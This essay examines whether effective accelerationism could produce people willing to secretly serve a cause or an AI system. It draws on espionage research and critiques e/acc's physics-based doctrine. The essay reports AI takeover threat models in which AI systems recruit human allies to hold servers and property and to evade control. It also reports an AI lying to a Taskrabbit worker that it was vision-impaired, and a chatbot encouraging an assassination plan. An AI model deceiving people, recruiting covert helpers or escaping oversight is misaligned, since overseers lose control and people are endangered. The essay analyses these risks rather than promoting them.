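# Effective accelerationism and the willingness to take risks in secret for a cause

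## The question, and what covert service asks of a person

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement whose members want artificial intelligence, and technology in general, to advance as fast as possible. Its earliest known mention is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. The name combines effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI, with accelerationism, an older strand of philosophy that welcomes the speeding-up of capitalism and technology. The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google and posts as @BasedBeffJezos. Members mostly regard the risk that AI will wipe out humanity as negligible. They dislike regulation and call people who disagree with them "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). Several well-known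 investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, have put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

Could a movement as loose and joking as e/acc produce people who would secretly serve its aims at the risk of prison or disgrace? Would any of them do the same for an AI system with aims of its own? Both questions are hypothetical, since no e/acc adherent is known to have done anything of the kind. They come up because people who write about AI risk have imagined such helpers. A paper for the British government's 2023 AI summit described terrorists, or "AI sympathizers" who see advanced machines as a stage of evolution, helping an AI system escape human control by giving it the goal of preserving itself. Gizmodo, reporting on the paper, considered this highly unlikely with the technology of the day. But some e/acc writing comes close to the sympathizers' view of evolution, which makes the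 movement an obvious place to look for such helpers.

### Why an AI system might want human helpers

The fullest version of the argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and that for some reason they coordinate against humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would have one obvious weakness, which is that they would run on servers that people own and can switch off.

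The AI systems would need property of their own, and human allies could help them get it. An ally could rent servers and buy premises in his own name, using money or inventions that the systems supplied. Because everything would be in a human's name, the authorities would find it hard to see what was going on. From that base the systems could earn more, recruit more people and build weapons. Karnofsky says they could recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats, and honest promises of good treatment once the machines are in charge. He does not include people who would help because they think the machines ought to win. Such people would need no bribe or threat, and would have less reason to change sides for a better offer.

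*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 conversation in which Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep its own mines, power plants and chip factories running if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is about fifty. Before then, an AI system that wiped out humanity would also wipe out its own supply chain. Lee thinks that even a society with an AI model making all the decisions would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse to work for it. A handful of secret helpers could not supply labor on that scale, but they would matter much earlier, when the AI system still had something to hide.

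The main doubt about all this is that an AI system can get human help without anyone's loyalty. This has already happened on a small scale. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) recount how, in early 2023, an AI hired a worker through the errand service Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, the AI said it was not a robot and had a vision impairment.

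Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, takes the idea much further. An AI agent with a credit card and a login can already hire people on freelance platforms, and a site called RentAHuman exists for this purpose. One listing from February 2026 asked for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club. That listing was a stunt, and some users call the whole site a scam. But Krook worries that agents could hire people for more serious errands that together make up a crime. If the tasks are small enough, the people who carry them out don't have to be criminals, because none of them has to know what the tasks add up to.

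Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about human leaders who might use AI to seize power, argues that AI systems could replace even loyal human supporters. An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty and do the work of a human spy. If that is right, human conspirators are mostly a liability, since any of them might talk.

I expect the doubt to apply to errands and most computer work, but less to jobs that depend on a trusted position. A stranger hired for an afternoon cannot enter an AI laboratory or approve a security review.

 

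### The four motives, and the record of American spies

Intelligence officers commonly explain why people spy with the mnemonic MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. According to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014), Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, seems to have been the first person to set it out in print. Money includes what money buys, such as schooling for one's children or a way out of the country. Ideology is belief in a cause or a system. Compromise means blackmail, or a mistake that a foreign service offers to cover up. Ego includes the wish to feel important, and often a wish for revenge on an employer.

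The list explains how people start spying better than why they continue. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, calls the list's explanations superficial and cites the case of Aldrich Ames. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 seeking $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy, and he intended to do it only once. The KGB officer there paid him, then drew him into a shared effort to keep him safe, and Ames went on spying for nine years.

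The best source of numbers is a series of studies for the US Defense Department. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, grouped by when they began. Herbig assigns each person one main motive, either the only one or the strongest of several.

| Main motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
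|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

"Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. It was the main motive for a quarter of the 209, and for just over a third of those who began after 1990. The category mixes belief in a cause with love of a homeland. Of the 65 people who had divided loyalties as a motive of any strength, 34 were naturalized citizens. A movement without a country can draw only on belief in its cause. The closest figure for that motive is the 24 people who, over nearly seven decades, acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

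These percentages vary with the cases counted. Herbig's 2008 study found divided loyalty in 57 percent of cases since 1990, according to Washingtonian, well above the share in the later count, which includes newer cases and more kinds of offense. Herbig also warns that assigning motives from press reports and court papers is subjective. Her data also cover only people the authorities found out about. If believers keep secrets better than people who spy for cash, they are underrepresented, and nobody knows by how much.

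### Five conditions

In this report, "risky covert service" means secret, knowing and sustained work for a cause or a master by someone who would face prison or disgrace if found out. It requires five things at once.

The motive has to come from the cause, because we learn little about a movement from a member who helps for money or under blackmail. Coercion also produces poor agents, whom Burkett describes as resentful and doing just enough to avoid punishment. Relying on belief runs into what economists call the free-rider problem. A supporter benefits from the victory whether or not he took risks for it, so it is in his interest to let others risk prison.

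Covert service also requires access, meaning a position that lets a person do what the secret master needs done. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for more than sixteen years without pay, was a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Without that job, her convictions would have been of little use to Havana. If the master were an AI system, the equivalent might be a job at an AI laboratory or a data center.

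The person must also be able to keep a secret, and some enthusiasts can't. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, wrote admiring emails to a jihadist website in London around 2000, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for disclosing his battle group's movements to the people who ran the site. When news broke in 2004 that the police had arrested the site's founder, Abujihaad blurted out to his roommate, "I think this is about me!" and began to cry. Two years later the roommate, by then under arrest himself, told investigators what Abujihaad had said.

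Only 56 of Herbig's 209 offenders spied for five years or more, while 92 either never managed to pass anything or lasted less than a year. The work is dull, and an agent has to keep performing in the job that provides the access while doing a second job they can tell no one about. Burkett notes that many agents burn out, break down or stop.

The last requirement is steadiness once caught, because a helper who talks can give away everyone else. The pressure to talk is heavy. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who ran sources inside the US government for China, mainly for money, was sentenced to more than fifteen years. A judge cut the sentence to five, partly because Kuo had cooperated fully in the prosecution of a friend. People who act from belief don't always stay steady either. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer who had lent secret documents to an Israeli handler for six years without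 pay, at first lied to the FBI, then pleaded guilty and told the judge, "It was a mistake." Of the 66 people in Herbig's latest group whose sentences she records, only three avoided prison, though 28 got less than five years. People who are exposed also lose their jobs and reputations, and sometimes their families.

Communism in the 1930s and 1940s is the benchmark for a movement that could supply people willing to serve it in secret. Hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a brighter future, according to War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach*. *The Big Breach* describes ideological spies as rare since the late 1970s. Kim Philby served Moscow unpaid from 1933 until he fled there in the early 1960s, and during that time he became a candidate to lead the British intelligence service he was betraying.

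### Four kinds of help

Most of what people do for a cause is very different from covert service, but the kinds of help are easy to confuse. Open advocacy is the most common. Someone who posts that AI should advance without limits, or lobbies against a safety bill, may be helping an AI system, but they do it publicly, legally, and often with approval from others.

People who help unwittingly need no conviction. The Taskrabbit worker had no idea whom he was helping. There is also a middle case, which spies call a false flag, where a person knows he is helping in secret but is deceived about whom he is helping. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, knew that he could go to jail for showing documents to Kuo, but he believed the information was going to Taiwan when it was going to China. An AI system could try the same trick by posing as a human comrade. A person willing to break the law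 for faster technology might then serve an AI system that he would never knowingly have served.

A single illegal act, especially an impulsive one, takes a moment's resolve, and sometimes a disturbed mind, while covert service takes years of self-control. The nearest case involving AI is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, which Krook discusses. Chail, who had a mental illness, told his chatbot companion in December 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot answered that this was "very wise." Police arrested him on royal grounds with a crossbow. He had planned the attack, so it was not quite impulsive, and the purpose was his own, but the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went through with it. The case shows that a conversation with a machine can help push someone into a grave crime, but not that it could get anyone to hold down a job at a laboratory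 for six years while secretly working for the other side.

The fourth kind is sustained secret service, the only kind that requires all five conditions. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department officer, and his wife Gwendolyn secretly served Cuba for three decades without pay because they were committed to the revolution.

### Making people willing, or merely containing them

Suppose the police arrest an engineer for secretly helping an AI system, and his profile has the e/acc label. Commentators would quickly blame the movement, and they might be right. The movement could have given him the belief, friends who admired it, and the nerve to act. But any large group of technologists will include a few people who are reckless, lonely, or angry with their employers, and one of them might have done the same thing as a member of another movement or of none.

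Espionage cases give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Of the 207 people Herbig could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 of them by foreign intelligence services, 22 by friends and 8 by relatives. These figures do not settle the matter, since a movement can prepare a person for years before he volunteers. Abujihaad contacted the website himself, to order its videos, but he then wrote to its staff with growing enthusiasm, and it is hard to say how much of that enthusiasm he already had when he made contact.

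A better test would compare adherents with engineers outside the movement who are the same age and have the same jobs and access. If adherents were no more likely to take risks in secret for a cause, membership would not explain the behavior. If they were more likely, the next question would be whether they became so after joining or joined because they were already inclined that way. The difference hardly matters to a laboratory's security staff, since the damage is the same, but it is important to anyone who wants to know whether e/acc itself is dangerous.

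## What effective accelerationism teaches

If e/acc can make people willing to take risks in secret, part of the reason should lie in what it teaches. Its doctrine begins with thermodynamics and ends with advice on how to live. Many people who use the label may never have read it, but anyone who served the cause out of belief would need a doctrine to believe in. The founders have set out most of theirs in one short post and a number of interviews.

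### From a tweet to a manifesto

Guillaume Verdon started the Beff Jezos account while he was working on secret projects at Google X, the company's experimental lab. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he recalled that he had felt watched there, and that having to mind what he said was starting to limit what he thought. He picked a name that would make people look for him at Amazon. He used the account to think aloud about where civilization was going, and he met Bayeslord and other future founders in Twitter's live audio rooms. After one long conversation they wrote up some notes, which became the first e/acc post.

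Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, in a tweet he later admitted was partly a joke. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users asked what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the technology industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers." In July he and Bayeslord published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon was about to found Extropic, which designs energy-saving AI chips, and he expected these to be his last two free weeks for ten years. The statement, a list of bullet points that the two men described as "quickly put together," went viral.

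### The argument from physics

According to Verdon and Bayeslord, matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more. They say that life, intelligence and capitalism all result from this tendency, and that all three adapt best when many variations compete without a central authority directing them. They conclude that people should stop trying to hold the process back and should help speed it up.

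In physics, free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or gasoline. Entropy is, loosely, how spread out and unusable energy has become. A car engine turns free energy into motion and then into waste heat, which raises entropy.

The claim about matter comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed a principle called "dissipative adaptation" in the 2010s. England built on a relation that another physicist, Gavin Crooks, published in 1999. Roll a billiard ball across a table, and friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. In principle the jiggling atoms of the cloth could all happen to push the ball back to where it started, but this is absurdly unlikely. Crooks worked out how unlikely:

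probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy the process adds to its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. If the ball gives up one joule of energy to a cloth at room temperature, the exponent is about 240 billion billion.

England used this to compare two possible outcomes of the same starting state. Other things being equal, the outcome reached by absorbing and releasing more energy is more likely, because it is harder to undo. The energy appears in an exponent, so small differences in energy can have a large effect on the odds. This is presumably why Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

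But England's result holds only under certain conditions. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies them in the derivation: the system must exchange heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, and something outside it must keep doing work on it. The universe as a whole meets neither condition, since as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it. England's result therefore cannot support the claims Verdon and Bayeslord base on it about what the universe favors.

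Other things are also seldom equal, because the likelihood of an outcome depends on how easily it would reverse as well as on the energy given off. A commenter on the essay points out that ease of reversal can matter far more, and nobody can calculate it except in very simple models. England warned in 2015 that systems do not always get better at absorbing energy. A glass absorbs energy from a singer's voice when the right note makes it hum, but sometimes the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet."

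The critic's most striking objection is that black holes account for so much of the universe's entropy that life's contribution is tiny by comparison. If a civilization that used all the energy of the Milky Way pushed a black hole off course to stop it from merging with another, it would prevent more entropy than it could produce in many times the present age of the universe. A civilization whose goal was to increase entropy would do better to let the black holes merge.

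Verdon and Bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of England's principle, suggesting that living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster. Natural selection does not need this explanation, because it requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in how many offspring survive. It also often favors organisms that use little energy. A bacterial spore, for example, can last for years while using almost none. A tree may not even give off more energy than bare soil would. The LessWrong critic thinks this depends on details such as the color of the soil, and notes that even sugar cane, one of the most efficient plants, converts only about 8 percent of the sunlight it receives.

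England's earlier work on self-replication has also been challenged. He proposed a minimum amount of heat that anything must give off to copy itself at a given speed. The website gentic.news reports that Artemy Kolchinsky proved in 2024 that the strongest version of this claim fails. That version requires a replicator that can decay directly back into the ingredients it grew from, and Kolchinsky showed that no replicator can both grow and decay in the way it assumes. If a replicator decays into waste products instead, the general link between speed and heat disappears.

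The claim about intelligence is easier to accept. An animal that notices patterns in its surroundings can find more food. But brains use a lot of energy, and most living matter on Earth is still plants and microbes, which have no brains.

Verdon and Bayeslord then describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources inside a larger one, civilization. They conclude that capitalism is "a form of intelligence" because money and materials flow to whichever meta-organisms are most useful. This is partly right, since prices do bring together knowledge that no single person has, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s. But this part of the argument no longer relies on physics. A market rewards what people will pay for, and a company that makes the same product with less energy usually does better.

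### Variation and central control

Verdon and Bayeslord cite a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a British geneticist and statistician, to argue that competition works better than direction. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Fitness here means roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves. Suppose half a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and the offspring take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population belongs to the more fertile type, and the average rises to two and a half. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed the same.

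The theorem is sound, but it is too narrow to support the doctrine. It covers only inherited differences, and only the change that selection produces while the environment stays the same. It gives no reason to want every kind of variety. Selection also depends on failure, since a population improves when its less fit members die or leave few descendants. Companies can fail without much harm to everyone else, but an experiment that killed all of humanity would leave nothing to select from.

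Hsu put a similar point to Verdon, suggesting that people who fear AI would welcome variation as long as the risk of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because important inventions are rare and extreme events, and a society that suppresses such events becomes stiff and eventually cracks. This argument seems too hasty, since manufacturers test new aircraft extensively before letting them carry passengers, and engineers still come up with new ones.

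The case against central control is the strongest part of effective accelerationism, and it doesn't depend on physics. Planners see only part of what is going on, and information loses detail as it passes up a hierarchy. Planners' models are also crude, because people have to be able to understand them. Whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls everything below it.

Verdon applies this to AI in the Manifold interview, where he says the greatest danger is a wide gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. He cites the AI company Anthropic's trouble that week with the US administration over its most advanced models. He argues that the trouble would never have arisen if Anthropic's rivals had owned equally strong models. He proposes open-source AI and a right to own computing power modeled on the Second Amendment's right to bear arms.

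All this supports spreading power out, which is not the same as going fast, because a race with no rules could leave one company far ahead of everyone else. Verdon says he used to want no centralization at all but now thinks some balance is important, with a government making a few broad choices, as the Federal Reserve does when it sets interest rates. He can imagine some regulation of AI one day, but for now he thinks it is best to have none.

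### From what nature favors to what is good

The conclusion of the argument is that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. Verdon has also put this in religious terms, writing in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

This would not follow even if every earlier step were right. A reader who commented under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills her to die, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The LessWrong critic adds that nature's preference cannot be very strong if people can choose whether to go along with it, as someone who falls out of an airplane cannot do with gravity.

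Verdon's main reply is that other standards of good are worse. Effective altruists, as he describes them, tend to want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. He thinks this leads to drugs, slot machines and TikTok. In his view pain is only the body's rough estimate of the danger to its survival, so he would rather aim at survival directly. He measures progress by how much free energy a civilization captures and uses to sustain itself and grow. The Kardashev scale, devised by a Soviet astronomer, similarly ranks civilizations by whether they can harness the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon compares people who complain that his measure neglects human beings to those who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the center of the universe.

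The comparison does not work because Galileo corrected a factual mistake about where the planets are, and caring more about people than about energy is not a factual mistake. A civilization could try to maximize many different physical quantities, and choosing one of them is as much a value judgment as choosing pleasure. A commenter on the LessWrong essay likened the focus on energy use to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. Verdon also does not keep to his own standard. He told Hsu that in physics suffering is "not even an objective thing," but in the same interview he urged people not to cause unnecessary suffering on the way to the future.

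The standard has also shifted since 2022. The original post was about turning free energy into entropy, while Verdon now talks mostly about persistence, meaning how long a civilization can keep itself going. He is working on a more formal version with followers of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises. The change makes the objection about black holes less damaging, but it also weakens the claim to be following a law of nature, since entropy rises whatever anyone does but no known law makes civilizations last.

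Verdon's other reply is a warning to "accelerate or die." He says people and countries that embrace technology will prosper, and those that resist it will fade away. He may be right about who will win, but the winners may not be good. The warning also gives people a reason to accelerate only if they care about what survives. A woman who wants her grandchildren to live, for example, gains nothing from a civilization of machines that outlasts them.

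He also says that nobody can stop progress. If so, it is hard to see why progress needs a movement to defend it, let alone why anyone should go to prison for it. His answer is that people can still make progress more or less painful, and decide whether to take part.

His advice to young people is quite ordinary. He tells them to work out how they can do most to move civilization up the Kardashev scale, which might mean joining a rocket company, a biotechnology firm or one of the less cautious AI laboratories. Mother Jones quotes an older post in which he called charity a waste, because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and told people to invest in inspiring startups instead. None of this is secret or illegal, and much of it pays well.

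### Whether humans have to survive

The statement in the 2022 post that alarms people most is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." The substrate is whatever a mind runs on, which for humans is living cells. Taken alone, the statement is fairly mild, since plenty of people who fear AI also think a mind could run on a computer, and some of them would like to be uploaded to one.

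Verdon and Bayeslord go further, saying that some members of the movement, including Verdon, are "post-humanists" who believe that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They call developing technologies for this one of the best ways to help civilization grow. They also argue that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared the new species branching off from it.

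This comes close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, but it does not amount to wanting people dead. The founders write of carrying the "light of consciousness" into machines, and a conscious machine might be our descendant, or one of us in a new form. A charitable reader could also read e/acc as a bet that markets will keep AI friendly, since machines that killed their customers would destroy most of what markets value.

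Verdon and Bayeslord want to spread consciousness, so it matters whether the machines would be conscious. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing. Verdon and Bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about intelligent zombies, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this, and nobody knows how to test it. If they are wrong, following their advice could extinguish consciousness.

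Hsu asked Verdon in 2026 what he would tell people who feel that nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution selects for creatures that want their own kind to continue, but he asked them to look at the contest impartially. He expects several futures to happen side by side. Some humans will alter their genes with the help of AI, others will merge with machines, and some machines will have no connection to people. He also expects humans who stay exactly as they are to die out gradually, and said he was "at peace" with all of it.

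He also said that he hopes for a symbiosis between humans and machines, with neither living as a parasite on the other. Aligning AI usually means making machines serve human wishes. Verdon would like alignment to go both ways, with human culture also supporting the "persistence of machines." He thinks that current AI systems have little interest in their own survival, but that if this changed, people who wanted to unplug them would provoke a war. Of everything he has said, this comes closest to a reason for helping an AI system for its own sake. But he is publicly proposing a change in culture, which he presents as a way to keep the peace.

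Other adherents want nothing of the kind. In a tweet reproduced in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, objected to a hostile description of the movement. He described himself as a moderate Democrat and said e/acc was about technological optimism and "creating as much human abundance as possible." An anonymous poster quoted by The New Atlantis urged people to build something for everyone who comes next, whether a family, a startup or a spaceship.

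People in both strands can support the same policies, since someone who wants a galaxy full of machine minds and someone who wants cheap electricity may both oppose an AI safety bill. They would disagree if an AI system tried to take over. For Tan's strand, a future without people would be a failure because nobody would be left to enjoy the abundance. A post-humanist might accept such a future, but would still have grounds to refuse the AI system if it meant to rule alone, given what Verdon says about concentrated power.

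Both founders have also repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, according to The New Atlantis. Bayeslord said he did not want to see another tweet claiming otherwise, and called "reliability engineering" valuable work. He added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." An engineer who makes a product reliable usually assumes that the company will release it, whereas many alignment researchers think their work might show that a system should not be released at all. Verdon does not support slowing down for alignment, and in 2026 he was still encouraging people to start a company rather than join an AI safety laboratory.

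### Other kinds of accelerationism

The older accelerationism goes back to French thinkers of the late 1960s and early 1970s, but it is most closely associated with Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land describes capitalism as a force with its own momentum that remakes society and will eventually leave humanity behind. Verdon and Bayeslord credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in this respect.

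Land and Verdon differ mostly in what they promise. Verdon says the process will bring longer lives, better health and settlements on Mars, while Land does not suggest that it will be good for people. Land has expressed support for e/acc, but others from the older scene scorn it. A blogger at Xenogothic who counts himself among the "original" accelerationists called it "a centrist accelerationism," and was amused that Tan seemed happy to agree.

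Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. It borrows Land's picture of technology and markets as a single self-improving machine, and it lists the Beff Jezos and Bayeslord accounts among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, that growth comes mainly from technology, and that free markets are the best way to produce it. He looks forward to abundant energy and intelligence, and to a human population of 50 billion, some of them on other planets. His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and the idea of existential risk, though he says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Like Verdon, he sees little need for charity, and Mother Jones quotes his line that "technological innovation in a market system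 is inherently philanthropic."

Andreessen insists that the machine works for human beings, and he shows no interest in replacing them. But his manifesto is in one respect more demanding than anything in the founders' post. He argues that slowing down AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. Someone who took this literally would have a strong motive to act that had nothing to do with thermodynamics or machine minds.

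Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more cautious variant called d/acc in late 2023. The "d" stands for "defensive" or "decentralized," among other things. Its supporters want to speed up protective technologies more than those that can harm people. The summit that ended with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) covered defenses against biological threats, secure software, decentralized AI and better ways for the public to find out what is true.

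Verdon and Buterin debated in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm. Both worry about concentrated power. But Buterin thinks people can choose which technologies to speed up, and that moving ahead carelessly risks losing control of AI. If Verdon is right that planners cannot foresee what will prove useful, such choices will often go wrong. Buterin's approach, however, requires people only to recognize that some inventions, such as vaccines, are much better suited to defense than to attack, not to predict every invention.

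Some neo-Nazis also use the word "accelerationism" for their plan to make society collapse through racist murder and terrorism, so that they can build a white state in its place. Their movement has nothing in common with e/acc except the name, since e/acc's supporters want civilization to grow without limit. Members of the neo-Nazi movement have killed people and gone to prison for it. Their crimes come up in any search for accelerationists who made sacrifices for their cause, but they are not evidence about e/acc.

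## Whether the doctrine gives a reason to accept prison or disgrace

In their main statements, the founders of e/acc tell people to start companies, work on useful technology and stay optimistic. They do not ask anyone to go to prison. A sincere believer might still conclude that the doctrine obliges him to take greater risks than the founders ask for. Whether he would be right depends mostly on how much one person can change and what he could do legally.

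### What the founders have said about violence and the law

In March 2023, Verdon and Bayeslord talked with Marc Andreessen and others in a live audio room on Twitter. In a volunteer's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Andreessen asks what might turn the dispute over AI violent. Bayeslord answers that "we" have talked about this a lot in private and that it is controversial to bring up. Verdon says that e/acc supporters and effective altruists go to the same parties and get along, and that "we're not encouraging violence anyway."

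They talked mostly about violence against people who build technology. Andreessen brought up Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs because he thought industrial society was a disaster. Andreessen said he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that people who literally believe the world is ending "would do anything." The same could be true of people who literally believe, as Andreessen wrote seven months later, that slowing AI down is a form of murder.

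Near the end, Bayeslord returned to the subject because some people had accused the movement of leaning toward violence. "I disavow any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc," he said. If some happened anyway, he wanted people to try to understand it and then mostly ignore it. He reasoned that acceleration is already happening and is part of how the universe works, so nobody needs violence to bring it about. The disavowal has no exceptions, but this reason for it is practical and would no longer hold if governments did manage to stop AI.

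Bayeslord was also talking only about physical violence. Covert service would more likely involve theft, leaks or lies, and the founders have been more relaxed about leaks. Around the time of the conversation, someone had posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) Bayeslord called this a step in the right direction, and Verdon said a culture of sharing weights by torrent would be "really awesome." A speaker listed as Amjad, who is not one of the founders, praised the leak most warmly. He wanted more leaks and predicted another Aaron Swartz, the activist who faced federal charges for downloading millions of academic articles and killed himself in 2013. But the founders were welcoming a leak that someone else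 had made, and neither told anyone to steal a model.

In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that he would "rather die" than let a world government control everyone with a single AI system, or else he would move to Mars with Elon Musk. This is the closest he comes to naming a cause worth dying for, and the cause is freedom from tyranny, not the good of a machine. The joke about Mars fits his usual preference for leaving a bad system and building a better one elsewhere. A footnote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* similarly expresses hope for an archipelago of "network states," new communities with different rules that would compete for members and money.

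### If acceleration will happen anyway

Bayeslord's reason for rejecting violence also counts against accepting prison, since nobody needs to give up their freedom for something that will happen anyway.

This argument takes the founders' claim more strictly than Verdon does. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said that "we're not on stiff rails" and that his theory makes only a statistical claim about the future. A trend can be reliable in the long run and still leave open how soon something happens and who controls it, so a believer could accept that AI will win in the end and still want that to happen ten years sooner. Verdon also believes in what he calls hyperstition, the idea that people make a future more likely by expecting it, which is inconsistent with thinking that nothing people do makes a difference.

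Faith in certain victory has not always made people passive. Marx taught that capitalism would give way to communism, and many people who believed him worked hard to bring this about. In the audio room, Andreessen told the story of Lenin, who spent years in exile writing for a fringe newspaper and then took power in a country made up mostly of farmers. Under Marx's scheme, a country had to industrialize under capitalism before a communist revolution could succeed. Andreessen meant the story as a warning about people who write about AI safety, but it also shows that a person can believe history is on his side and still refuse to wait for it. Such a belief may even make risks easier to bear, because the believer expects that they will not be in vain.

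Marxists, however, expected organized workers to make the revolution, so people who believed it was inevitable still had work to do. The founders of e/acc expect markets to bring about most of the change, and they ask for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process." Someone with that faith can serve the cause by taking an ordinary job at a technology company. Belief in inevitability therefore weakens the case for sacrifice more in e/acc than it did in Marxism.

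Even if one person can make a difference, the free-rider problem remains. Suppose that advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, that each person saved would live another thirty years, and that an engineer could bring it one day closer by committing a crime. He would save about 27,000 lives, but averaged over the more than eight billion people who might benefit, the gain would be about 52 minutes of extra life each. If he risked ten years in prison, he would be much better off letting someone else commit the crime.

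Verdon assumes that people and companies act in their own interest, so his argument does not rely on altruism. He thinks markets turn their greed into benefits for everyone, and he says accelerationists can expect money, status and a better chance of passing on their genes and ideas. An engineer in prison could expect very little of this, and if he had worked for the cause in secret, he would not have spread his ideas either.

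Verdon admires people with the discipline to ignore immediate rewards, and he took a real risk himself when he left a secure career in quantum computing to start his company. But that risk came with a chance of wealth and fame, and he would not have faced arrest if the company had failed.

### Serving through a company, or serving a master

Verdon usually advises frustrated engineers to quit and build a company. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said this was a better way to change the world than pressuring politicians or starting a nonprofit. If Verdon is right, engineers can do their duty to the cause and get rich without needing to break the law.

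This holds only while companies may legally do what the cause needs. If governments banned large training runs, founding a company would no longer be a substitute for breaking the law, and a believer would then be most tempted to break it. Markets also don't pay for everything that helps a cause. Verdon told Manifold that arguing with his critics takes time he could spend building chips. He does it because he thinks culture decides where talent and money go. So he accepts that the cause needs some work no customer will pay for, although arguing with critics is legal and has made him well known.

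Another objection is that e/acc supporters praise openness and competition, while a covert helper hides his actions and takes instructions. The founders often defend secrecy, which weakens the part about hiding. Both began under false names, and Bayeslord was still anonymous at the end of 2023. Verdon thinks anonymity protects people who criticize the powerful. He also says the movement's jokes were deliberate camouflage that helped it grow unnoticed.

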